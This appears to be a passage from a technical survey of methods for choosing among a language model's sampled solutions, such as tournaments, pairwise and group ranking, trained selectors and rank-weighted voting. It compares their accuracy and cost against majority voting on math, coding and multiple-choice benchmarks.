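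Rewriting the solutions as formal proofs also seemed to help. In a small test on 120 AIME solutions, the verifier mislabeled 7% of both the correct and the incorrect solutions, compared with 11% and 12% without the rewriting step.

Zhao and colleagues found that drawing more samples raised the verifier's chance of picking a correct answer, even on problems where the pool already contained one. Although a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that could get a high score by luck, it is also more likely to include a correct solution with every step justified, which is easier to verify. They attribute the improvement to this difference in the quality of the writing.

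The full procedure costs about $650 per problem at $5 per million tokens. One check produces about 13,000 tokens, so checking 200 solutions 50 times each produces about 130 million. Zhao and colleagues reduced the cost to about $200 by first checking each solution ten times, dropping those with an average below 0.2, and keeping at most 15 solutions per answer. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks lowered the cost to $12 but also reduced accuracy. On MATH, this version solved 456 problems, four fewer than the larger model's majority vote.

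### Knockout tournaments

In a pairwise knockout, the software pairs up the candidates, a model picks the better one in each pair, and the winners go on to the next round. Every comparison eliminates one candidate, so N candidates need N − 1 comparisons. The comparisons within a round can run at the same time, but the rounds must run in sequence, and doubling the number of candidates adds one round.

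A correct solution may lose an early match and be eliminated. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) reports that judges preferred the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches against an incorrect one, depending on the task and model. If a pool of eight contains only one correct solution, that solution has to win three matches. At these rates, and if the outcomes are independent, it wins all three 48% to 79% of the time. In a pool of 64, it has to win six matches, and its chance falls to between 23% and 62%.

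Losing one correct solution matters less when the pool contains several. Guan and Du redrew the pairings five times per problem and found that accuracy changed little, which they attribute to most problems having more than one correct candidate. A knockout is therefore riskiest when only one or two samples reached the correct answer, as is often the case when that answer is outnumbered.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that a knockout tournament can make the chance of failure as small as desired by using more candidates and repeating each comparison more often. The proof requires that the model sometimes solves the problem and that its comparisons are right more often than chance. Like the jury theorem, it therefore doesn't apply to problems where the model systematically prefers a wrong solution.

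Guan and Du's own method tries to make each match more reliable by using five model calls to compare the solutions on different aspects, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. Each call can favor one solution or report no preference, and the majority decides the match. To counter the influence of order, the software asks every question twice, swapping the solutions the second time. A knockout among eight candidates has seven matches, so it takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 calls.

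The table separates the effect of comparing solutions from the effect of naming aspects. The pools contained eight solutions per problem, and two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, judged them.

| How the judge chose | Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | GPT-5.2, AIME | GPT-5.2, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scored each solution alone on named aspects | 96.7% | 50.5% | 78.0% | 36.6% |
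| compared pairs with one general question, asked five times | 95.3% | 49.5% | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| compared pairs on five named aspects | 98.0% | 54.8% | 82.7% | 39.8% |

HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The third method was the most accurate in every column, but comparing pairs with a general question was worse than scoring solutions alone on named aspects. The same was true in five of the six remaining tests, on academic questions and chess. So showing the judge two solutions together does not always help, and the criteria in the prompt can matter more. Guan and Du's method is more accurate, but they estimate that it can use about four times as many input tokens as isolated scoring on the same aspects.

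### Giving every candidate several opponents

Comparing every solution with every other avoids early elimination, but it takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N candidates, or 120 for 16. Singh and colleagues instead use a Swiss system, as in chess tournaments, where nobody drops out and players with similar results meet. The software first gives every candidate a minimum number of comparisons, then uses the rest to compare candidates that are close in the ranking. For 16 candidates, they allowed between 16 and 48 comparisons.

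In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10. The result counts more if the ratings are far apart:

w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ),

where r_i and r_j are the two ratings and τ is a small minimum weight. A candidate's score is the weighted share of its comparisons that it won, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose a solution beats one rival by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7. The win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss a weight of 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or 0.86. A simple count of wins would give 0.5.

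On coding and mathematics benchmarks, this method improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over scoring each solution in isolation, with the same models generating and judging the solutions. However, it focuses on pairs of candidates with similar scores, which are often hard to tell apart, so the verdict may change when the model compares them again.

### Bradley–Terry ranking from random pairs

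Another approach is to give each candidate a few random opponents and estimate a ranking from the results. If the software simply counted wins, a candidate that happened to draw weak opponents would have an advantage. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each candidate i a score s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

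Candidates with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The software looks for the scores that best explain the observed results, by maximizing

Σ log P(winner beats loser) − (λ/2) Σ s_i².

The first sum runs over the comparisons and the second over the candidates. A win against a strong candidate raises a score more than a win against a weak one. Without the second term, a candidate that had won all its comparisons would get an infinite score. The second term also fixes the overall level of the scores, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and count a tie as half a win for each side.

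They compared each of 20 candidates with four random opponents. Each comparison involves two candidates, so this takes 20 × 4 / 2 = 40 calls, which can all run at once. Comparing all pairs would take 190. On 192 programming problems, one sample from Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 61% of the time, the top-ranked candidate 72%, and an oracle that always picks a correct candidate if there is one 83%. The 40 comparisons achieved half of the gain possible from selection.

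### Reading many candidates in one call

GenSelect, the method of Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, puts up to 16 solutions into one prompt. The model groups them by final answer, explains the contradictions between the groups, examines the solutions that remain plausible and returns the number of the best one. The prompt contains summaries of the solutions to save space, since including the full reasoning gave no significant benefit in early experiments.

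For larger pools, GenSelect runs a knockout with groups larger than pairs. With 64 candidates, four calls each choose one of 16, and a fifth call chooses among the four winners. A pairwise knockout would need 63 calls in six rounds. Using fewer calls did not reduce accuracy, which stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

The researchers tested GenSelect on 256 problems from the AIME and HMMT contests of 2024 and 2025. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, generated 64 solutions to each problem and served as the judge.

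| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| majority vote | 68.4% |
| single-solution verifier | 69.1% |
| comparison in groups | 72.1% |
| comparison in groups, repeated eight times, then a vote on the choices | 73.4% |
| oracle | 85.2% |

The single-solution verifier solved two more problems than the vote, and the repeated comparison solved 13 more. A perfect selector would have solved 43 more, so the repeated comparison still missed most of the possible gain. In another setup, which repeated the comparison 32 times, QwQ-32B did better than the vote on HMMT but solved one problem fewer than the vote on the 2025 AIME.

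Comparisons use computing power that could instead generate more samples. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues therefore tested a vote over 2N samples against a method that generates N samples, runs N comparisons and takes a vote over the comparisons' choices.

| Total calls | DeepSeek-R1-0528: all samples | DeepSeek-R1-0528: half comparisons | QwQ-32B: all samples | QwQ-32B: half comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
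| 8 | 82.8% | 82.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 16 | 84.4% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| 32 | 84.4% | 87.1% | 68.0% | 71.9% |

For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the stronger model, four samples with four comparisons solved one problem fewer than a vote over eight samples. Comparison did better than the larger vote only from eight samples up, where doubling the number of votes helped little or not at all. For QwQ-32B, comparison did better at every number of samples tested. Each comparison was counted as one sample in this test, although the two may differ in length. Comparisons also take longer in practice, because they can start only after the model has finished the solutions.

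### What repeated judging cannot fix

Averaging many judgments removes random variation, but not a judge's consistent preference for a wrong solution. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much each contributes. For a pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, let p be the chance that a complete round of scoring puts the incorrect one level or ahead. Then

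p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If p is 0.3, they are 0.09 and 0.21. More judging often pushes p toward 0 or 1. Both terms are zero when p is 0, but when p is 1 only the variance is zero, and the judge ranks the pair wrongly every time. Repeated judging thus has the same limitation as a majority vote over many samples.

Buvanesh and colleagues estimated bias and variance for two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on mathematics, coding and puzzles. As they increased the amount of judging, variance generally fell, while bias fell at first and then leveled off. They estimate that with enough judging, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking errors.

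They also propose SCORPIO, which shuffles the candidates, divides them into groups of four and has the model score all four in one call. It repeats this with new groups and averages each candidate's scores. For a pool of 128, one round takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for isolated scoring. In mathematics and puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative, which was either isolated scoring or Singh and colleagues' Swiss system. In coding, all three methods were about equally accurate at their best. SCORPIO's accuracy was still an average of 14.3 points below the oracle's.

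Choosing opponents by the Swiss system produced more variance than grouping them at random, probably because close pairs are hard to judge, but it produced less bias on the coding problems. Scoring solutions individually produced more bias than scoring them together, but on coding, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups. GenSelect's accuracy hardly changed with group size, so the best size probably depends on the model and the task.

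### Writing a new solution from the candidates

A model can read the candidates and write its own solution instead of picking one. It can then be right even when every candidate is wrong, so oracle accuracy is no longer an upper limit, but it may also lose a correct answer that was in the pool.

Singh and colleagues observed such losses in Recursive Self-Aggregation, which repeatedly combines groups of four solutions into new ones. With both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share of pools with at least one correct solution fell with each round on coding problems. A correct solution that differs from the rest can disappear when the model merges it with several wrong ones.

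Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the best candidates. After ranking 20 programs, their system discards the bottom quarter and has the model rewrite the other 15, using the criticism from the comparisons. The top five also stay in the pool unchanged. After three such rounds, each program gets ten random opponents for the final ranking. The total number of calls is

20 + 3 × (40 + 15) + 100 = 285.

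The method uses the original samples, three rounds of 40 comparisons and 15 rewrites, and a final set of comparisons. On the 64 hard problems, accuracy rose from 23% after the first ranking to 50% at the end. Much of this gain came from better candidates, since the chance that a random program in the pool was correct rose from 11% to 36%.

On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects, two rounds of the same rewriting lowered the accuracy of the top-ranked answer from 58.5% to 54.3%, while a majority vote over the same pools improved by 3.1 points. Accuracy rose in mathematics, physics and biology and fell sharply in the humanities and social sciences, but most subjects had fewer than 16 questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rewriting amplifies the judge's mistakes where its comparisons are unreliable.

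When a model writes a new solution after reading candidates, a correct result doesn't prove that the candidates helped, because the model might have solved the problem without them. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) describes a way to separate these effects. It tests Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on sets of four candidates with no correct answer, exactly one, or at least two. In one condition the model reads the solutions, in another only their final answers, and in a third only the problem. If it does as well with the problem alone, the gain comes from the extra attempt. If it does as well with only the final answers as with the full solutions, it is not using the candidates' reasoning. In 220 of the 472 sets, all four candidates are wrong, so any correct result must be new.

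A system can also examine the solutions only when their answers disagree. *ReSolve* (2026) accepts the common answer if the samples agree. Otherwise, a model checks, repairs or completes the candidates and adds its new solutions to the pool, until the system accepts an answer or reaches its limit on calls. This saves computation on easy problems, but if nearly all samples share a wrong answer, the system would accept it without checking the solutions.

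### Training a model to choose

The methods described so far rely on prompts, but developers can also train a model to choose. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA did this for GenSelect, which they introduced as part of their work for a mathematics competition. They made groups of 2 to 16 solution summaries, each with at least one right and one wrong solution, and had QwQ-32B choose from each group. It chose correctly only a little more than half the time, and they kept the 565,000 correct choices, out of about a million, as training examples.

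Moshkov and colleagues also wanted to reduce the computation needed to choose a solution, because a comparison could be as long as an original solution. They trained models to write only a summary of the comparison, of at most 2,048 tokens, which lowered accuracy by 1% to 2% in early experiments. Their winning competition entry solved 34 of 50 problems, but it did not use GenSelect because the time limit was too strict.

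*The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces AggLM, a model that learns by trial and error instead of copying another model's choices. The Meta researchers started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. AggLM reads eight solutions and writes a final one, which may adopt a candidate, correct it or combine several. The model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes the kinds of responses that earned rewards more likely.

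The mix of training pools affects the trained model's accuracy. If the majority is nearly always right, a model can earn most of the rewards by following it. If the majority is always wrong, correct responses are rare and the model has little to learn from. The researchers used all of their pools with a wrong majority and added half as many with a right one. The trained model scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 46.1% when trained only on pools with a wrong majority and 46.7% when trained on all the available pools, nearly three quarters of which had a right majority.

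A single sample scored 35.7% on this contest, a vote over eight samples 45.9%, and the untrained model with the same prompt 44.9%. At least one of the eight candidates was correct 61.4% of the time. The trained model beat the vote by only about one problem out of 30, but it also beat the vote on three other contests, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues found the largest gains in pools where the leading answer had few votes. When most candidates agreed, AggLM did about as well as the vote.

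*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026), a later NVIDIA study, trained the same Qwen3-1.7B model to return only the number of the best candidate. This makes training easier because software can check all the candidates in advance instead of grading a new solution each time. Each training pool had at least one correct candidate, but no more than half were correct, so picking at random would fail at least half the time.

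| Choosing among eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sample | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% |
| majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% |
| untrained 1.7B selector | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| trained 1.7B selector | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% |
| untrained 8B selector | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% |
| oracle | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The untrained small model was hardly better than picking a solution at random and far worse than the vote on both AIME contests. Training raised it to about the level of an untrained model nearly five times as large. On AIME, the trained model only matched the vote, since its 1.7-point lead is half a problem out of 30. On HMMT, where voting was no better than a single sample, the trained model gained 11 points.

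Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned problem-solving so thoroughly that it could not follow an instruction to choose between solutions. This might also explain why, without further training, the same model came close to matching the majority vote in the AggLM tests, where the prompt asked it to write a solution.

The trained selector also worked on solutions from stronger models. Choosing among eight solutions from Qwen3-8B, it scored 56.3% on HMMT, compared with 50.0% for a majority vote. Training on mathematics improved its choices among programs too, but training on programs helped less with mathematics, possibly because unit tests sometimes accept faulty code and reject correct code.

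A model can also be trained to solve problems and choose among solutions together. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a model that generates candidates, combines them, and is rewarded when the final answer is correct. The candidates always come from the current version of the model, so it trains on the kinds of mistakes it will encounter in use.

### Parallel attempts at the leading laboratories

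Leading laboratories also build parallel attempts into their products. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, says Google's Deep Think mode explores several hypotheses at once. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the January 2026 version scored about 90% on olympiad-level problems with the most computing power. Aletheia, the company's mathematics agent, scored slightly higher with less computing power. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46%, compared with at most 38% for Deep Think. Human experts graded the results. These scores measure whole systems, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement comes from generating better solutions and how much from choosing well.

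Better selection among attempts could still improve the newest models' results. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agent tasks, Buvanesh and colleagues report that the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts was higher than the share solved in one attempt, by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

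## Vote and comparison agent on the same candidates

A comparison agent beats the vote if it recovers more correct answers than it loses. On the same candidate pools, the difference in accuracy between the two is

recovery rate × share of pools where the correct answer is outnumbered − loss rate × share of pools where it leads.

Pools without a correct candidate don't affect the comparison, because both methods fail on them. Suppose the correct answer leads in 64% of pools, is outnumbered in 20% and is absent from 16%. If the agent picks a wrong answer in 5% of the pools where the correct one leads, it loses 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 percentage points relative to the majority vote. To beat the vote overall, it must pick the correct answer in more than 3.2/20, or 16%, of the pools where that answer is outnumbered.

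The required recovery rate rises steeply as the vote gets better:

| Pools | Correct answer leads | Correct answer outnumbered | Recovery needed at a 2% loss rate | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 AIME problems | 27% | 47% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| the example above | 64% | 20% | 6% | 16% | 32% |
| Ma and Zhang's contest problems | 78.4% | 9.3% | 17% | 42% | 84% |

On the contest problems in the last row, an agent with a 12% loss rate could not beat the vote even if it picked the correct answer every time that answer was outnumbered.

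Agents with the same accuracy gain over the vote can have different recovery and loss rates. With the shares from the example, an agent that recovers 41% and loses 5% gains 5 points. An agent that recovers 73% and loses 15% also gains 5 points, but it overturns three times as many correct answers.

In published results, comparison agents have both raised and lowered accuracy relative to majority vote. Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-120b choose among an 8-billion-parameter model's five most common answers when agreement among its samples was below 80%. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on their test problems (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.9) but lowered it by 1.1 points on their development problems.

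*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) found that letting a language model overrule the majority made a system less accurate than the plain vote. Three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions and then voted, and the language model read the debates before deciding whether to overrule them. The vote split two to one on 39% of the questions, and the minority was right in about a quarter of those splits. A small statistical classifier raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, using features of the debate such as how often each side changed its position or introduced new arguments. It recovered fewer correct minority answers than the language model but also overturned fewer correct majorities. These votes came from different models after a discussion, so the result may not carry over to independent samples from one model.

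### Ranking eight stored solutions

The largest direct comparison is by Ji and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview) in June and July 2026. The model answered 16,278 multiple-choice questions at temperature 1.0, at least 16 times each. If a question had too few correct or too few wrong solutions, the software collected more, up to 128 in total. The researchers then drew five pools of eight stored solutions for each question, 81,390 pools in all. Nearly three quarters of the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects. The rest came from GPQA, MedXpertQA, Humanity's Last Exam and MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries.

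In a separate call at temperature 0, the same model read each question with its eight solutions in random order and ranked the solutions from best to worst. The prompt left out the letter each solution had chosen, although the written explanation probably often made it clear. The researchers then applied several selection rules to the same pools and rankings.

| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
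| one random solution | 42.5% |
| first place in a randomly shuffled ranking | 42.5% |
| majority vote | 63.8% |
| first place in the agent's ranking | 69.0% |
| votes weighted by the agent's ranking | 70.8% to 71.0% |

The agent's first choice beat the vote by 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 5.6). It was ahead on all five benchmarks, by 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, 5.9 on GPQA, 7.9 on MedXpertQA and 10.6 on MuSR.

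### Weighting votes by the ranking

The most accurate rule is a weighted vote in which solutions near the top of the ranking count more. If k is the number of candidates and i is a solution's place, counted from 0 at the top, its vote has the weight

w_i = (k − i)^t.

The exponent t sets how much influence the ranking has. At t = 0, every weight is 1, which gives the plain vote. At t = 2, the weights in a pool of eight are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. At t = 5, the top-ranked solution has a weight of 32,768 and the other seven together have 29,008, so the top-ranked solution's answer always wins.

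Combining the vote with the agent's ranking can give the right answer even when each alone is wrong. In a made-up pool, four solutions give the wrong answer B, three give the correct answer A, and one gives another wrong answer, C, so the vote picks B. The agent ranks C first, then the three A solutions, then the four B solutions.

| t | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
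| 0 (vote) | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 18 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | 110 | 30 | 64 | A |
| 4 | 4,322 | 354 | 4,096 | A |
| 5 (first choice) | 27,708 | 1,300 | 32,768 | C |

The majority vote fails because B is the most common answer, and the agent's top-ranked solution is wrong because the agent overrated it. The weighted vote succeeds because one overrated solution rarely changes the result when several correct ones rank just below it. A common wrong answer also loses if most of its solutions rank low.

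In Ji and colleagues' pools, accuracy was almost the same for t = 2, 3 and 4, which suggests that the exact choice matters little on average, but the best value differed between benchmarks and models. Ji and colleagues compared the six values of t on the same questions they report results for, so the best figure may be slightly too high. They recommend comparing the vote, the first choice and a few weightings fixed in advance on separate questions with known answers.

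### Common and rare correct answers

The agent's advantage depended on how many of a question's stored solutions were correct.

| Share of stored solutions that were correct | Questions | First choice compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, below 12.5% | 2,407 | +6.0 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 10,269 | +7.9 points |
| above 62.5%, below 100% | about 3,240 | −3.2 points |

The number of questions in the last row follows from the other counts. For each of the remaining 363 questions, the stored solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so the two methods always tied.

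Correct solutions dominated on only about a fifth of the questions, probably in part because Ji and colleagues' prompts steered the samples toward different answer options. With ordinary prompts, they might dominate more often. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same, the agent's first choice would lose its advantage once correct solutions dominated on about 70% of the questions.

The researchers also measured how often the agent ranked a correct solution above a wrong one from the same pool, where 50% is what chance would give. On the questions with the fewest correct solutions, the figure was below 50%, so the agent tended to prefer the wrong ones. It then rose quickly as correct solutions became more common. The researchers described the rise with the curve

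R(p) = 0.5 + A × S(β × [logit(p) − logit(m)]),

where p is the share of stored solutions that are correct, logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and S is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. A is the height of the rise and β its steepness. At p = m, the curve has completed half of its rise. Across four benchmarks, m was 14.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones. The curve can't fall below 0.5, so it does not capture the worst rankings.

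The pattern was almost the same, with m at 12.2%, when Ji and colleagues used 12,184 pools that each contained exactly two correct solutions and six wrong ones. The number of correct solutions in the prompt therefore explains little of it, and the questions themselves must differ. When the model seldom finds the right answer to a question, its correct solutions are also harder to tell from its wrong ones. The agent is thus least reliable on the questions where correct answers are most likely to be outnumbered. It still gained 6.0 points over the vote in the first row of the table, because the vote almost always fails there and even a poor ranking sometimes puts a correct solution first.

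### Pool size and cost

Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of 2 to 16 solutions on about 11,200 questions. With two candidates, the agent's first choice was 13.5 points ahead of the vote. The lead shrank as the pools grew but remained statistically significant up to 12 candidates. The difference was +0.75 points with 14 candidates (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 1.55) and −0.34 with 16 (−1.15 to 0.44).

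A large gain with two candidates is unsurprising, because a vote between two samples is no better than a single sample. When the two disagree, any method that picks the right one more than half the time will help. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports a smaller gain of the same kind. With two samples from Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, weighting the vote with a small verifier raised the score from 70.0% to 72.7%. But ties do not explain the agent's lead in somewhat larger pools. In Ji and colleagues' data, votes over odd numbers of solutions, which tie less often, scored within 0.4 points of the average for the neighboring even numbers.

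The researchers left out pools with no correct solution, so pools of six in which less than a quarter of the solutions were correct had exactly one correct solution. The agent was 40.1 points ahead of the vote in these pools, so it must have picked the correct solution at least 40% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. In pools of 16 with one to three correct solutions, the agent led by 20.8 points. In pools where at least a quarter of the solutions were correct, the vote led by 4.0 points with six candidates and 8.2 with 16.

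Ji and colleagues say the lead shrinks because larger pools let correct answers gather enough votes to win. Ranking 16 solutions in one call may also be harder than ranking six. They tested pool size only with the agent's first choice, so a weighted vote might still have an advantage with 16 candidates.

The agent added little to the cost when pools were small, but the extra spending per 1,000 additional correct answers rose from $0.10 with two candidates to $0.39 with six and $6.28 with 14. These figures depend on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's low price of $0.28 per million output tokens and on the researchers' assumption that 90% of the input would qualify for a much lower cached price. The researchers also estimated token counts from the length of the stored text, so the real cost was higher if that text left out the model's hidden reasoning.

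These figures do not show whether the money would be better spent on more samples, because the agent's method always uses one more call than the vote. GenSelect's equal-compute test is a better guide because it gave both methods the same number of calls.

### Changing the generator or the agent

Ji and colleagues tested whether the gain depended on the model that wrote the solutions by generating new pools with another model, Mimo v2.5, once with reasoning off and once with it on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked both pools. The table shows the results for 11,241 questions with 16 candidates each.

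| Solutions written by | Majority vote | DeepSeek's first choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo v2.5, reasoning off | 20.3% | 57.7% | +37.4 points |
| Mimo v2.5, reasoning on | 61.8% | 64.8% | +3.0 points |

The gains differ by a factor of more than ten, although the agent ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 84.9% of pairs for each version of Mimo, measured on a slightly larger set of matched questions. The break-even condition explains the difference. When the vote is right only 20% of the time, the agent can overturn few correct answers and potentially fix many wrong ones.

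The 37-point gain probably overstates what comparison can do in ordinary use. Without reasoning, Mimo may often have argued for whichever option the prompt suggested, which would explain the vote's very low score. DeepSeek had its reasoning mode on, so it could also have solved many of the questions itself and then chosen a solution that matched its answer. Separating this effect from the benefit of comparing would require DeepSeek's score on the same questions without Mimo's solutions.

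Changing the agent had a smaller effect, at least on easier questions. When Mimo ranked DeepSeek's solutions to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, it ordered 90.1% of pairs correctly with reasoning and 88.6% without, compared with 90.7% for DeepSeek. Removing reasoning made a bigger difference on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. There, Mimo ordered 81.5% of pairs correctly with reasoning and 74.5% without, compared with 83.6% for DeepSeek.

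### How much the explanations helped

A comparison agent might prefer a solution because it has followed the reasoning, or because it recognizes the right answer. Ji and colleagues examined this with 713 pools of solutions to questions from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. In every pool, correct solutions were in the minority. DeepSeek ranked each pool five times, with different information each time.

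| Information shown | Pairs with the correct candidate ranked higher |
|---|---|
| answers and explanations | 68.4% |
| answers only | 65.4% |
| explanations only | 65.5% |
| answers moved to other candidates | 56.8% |
| explanations moved to other candidates | 48.2% |

Swapping the explanations between solutions lowered the result from 65.5% to 48.2%, which is about chance. The researchers conclude that the agent relies on the match between an explanation and its answer. This is weaker evidence of careful checking than it may seem, because the swap can put a correct solution's explanation under a wrong solution's label. An agent that paid any attention to the explanations would then score worse.

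The second row shows that giving the agent the full solutions instead of the answers alone added only three percentage points on these questions. This raises a more serious doubt, because much of the agent's ability to find outnumbered answers may come from what it already knows about the question. If so, it would be of little help where it shares a misconception with the generator, which is most likely when they are the same model.

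### Discussion instead of ranking

Ji and colleagues tested whether discussion among the models that wrote the candidates could rescue a correct minority, using 2,450 medical questions from MedXpertQA with three runs per question. In the open committee, five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered independently, then answered again after seeing each other's answers, confidence and evidence. A final judge read the responses from both rounds. In the evidence board, a program collected the evidence from five independent responses and gave it to the judge without the responders' names, the vote counts or any indication of which answer each item supported.

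| Method | Accuracy | Tokens used (single answer = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| single answer | 39.9% | 1.0 |
| vote over five answers | 41.1% | 5.0 |
| evidence board | 41.9% | 6.1 |
| open committee | 42.2% | 10.7 |

The committee beat the vote by 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.9) and used more than twice as many tokens. When a wrong answer outnumbered a correct first answer, the committee kept that wrong answer 73% of the time and the evidence board 60%. They therefore recovered the correct answer in at most 27% and 40% of these cases. The evidence board may have done better because the vote counts were hidden from it, but it also skipped the second round, so the cause is uncertain.

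Longer discussions didn't consistently improve accuracy either. In a separate test, the researchers connected five agents in each of four network layouts and required six rounds of discussion, which used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single answer. When the agents could stop early, more than 90% of the discussions ended after the first round.

On the same 2,450 questions, ranking stored solutions beat the vote by 7.9 points, a much larger gain than the committee's. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the ranked pools contained eight solutions from prompts designed to make them differ, while the committee's members all worked at temperature 0. Still, the committee's members could see which answer was popular before they answered again, whereas the ranking agent read independent solutions without the vote counts.

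### Fixed pools beyond multiple choice

Ji and colleagues' replay covers only multiple-choice questions, where a model can be right by luck and the agent can use the options to solve the question itself. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a similar benefit on problems without answer options. On harder MATH problems, a single sample was right 48.8% of the time, their critics and comparison agents reached 71.2%, and oracle accuracy was 75.0%. They report that a majority vote did substantially worse than their method.

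On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school math problems, their pairwise comparison method closed 77% to 80% of the gap between single-sample and oracle accuracy at every pool size tested, from two to eight candidates. This is consistent with the shrinking lead in the multiple-choice experiment, because that lead is measured against a majority vote, which also improves with more samples.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also varied what the agent could read while keeping the same candidates, which were software repairs by Qwen3.6-27B. At least one repair was correct for 79.2% of the tasks. Without access to the rest of the code, the agent preferred the correct repair in about 54% of pairs, and its chosen repairs solved 67.0% of the tasks. With access, these figures rose to 59% and 69.6%. In other tests, an agent whose preferences did not match correctness produced worse results than no selection.

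### Majority of the Bests

Scores for individual solutions can also be combined with votes. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) starts from best-of-N, a common method that returns the solution scored highest by a reward model. A reward model is a type of single-solution verifier trained to rate responses. When its scores are unreliable, the top solution may rank first because the model overrated it, and a different set of samples could produce a different winner.

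Majority of the Bests draws m of the N scored solutions at random, with replacement, and records the answer of the highest-scoring one. It repeats this many times and returns the answer recorded most often. With m = 1, this is the plain majority vote, and a larger m gives the scores more influence.

The software does not actually have to draw the subsets. The solution in place j from the bottom wins if all m draws come from the lowest j solutions, but not all from the lowest j − 1. Its chance of winning is therefore

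(j/N)^m − ((j − 1)/N)^m.

An answer's total is the sum of these chances over its solutions, so the method is another vote weighted by rank. Its weights can be very close to those of Ji and colleagues. The table compares the two rules' weights for eight candidates, as shares of the total weight.

| Place from the top | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (k − i)^t with t = 2 | 31% | 24% | 18% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
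| Majority of the Bests with m = 3 | 33% | 25% | 18% | 12% | 7% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |

In large pools, a subset size of m corresponds roughly to an exponent t of m − 1. The subsets must be much smaller than the pool, because if m equals the pool size N, the top solution appears in at least 63% of the subsets and wins each time, so the method reduces to best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues set m to the square root of N or choose it automatically, with similar results.

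Their theory also shows when such a combination can rescue an outnumbered answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a sample is right with probability p. Let c be how many times more likely a correct solution is than a wrong one to get a score near the very top. Under mild conditions, the chance that best-of-N is right approaches

c × p / (1 − p + c × p)

as the number of samples grows. If p is 0.4, the correct answer loses a large vote. With c = 2, best-of-N is right 57% of the time, and Majority of the Bests is right almost always because the correct answer is the more frequent winner. With c = 1.2, best-of-N is still right 44% of the time, but Majority of the Bests almost always returns the wrong answer. Combining votes with a weak score can therefore make an error more certain, just as a larger plain vote can.

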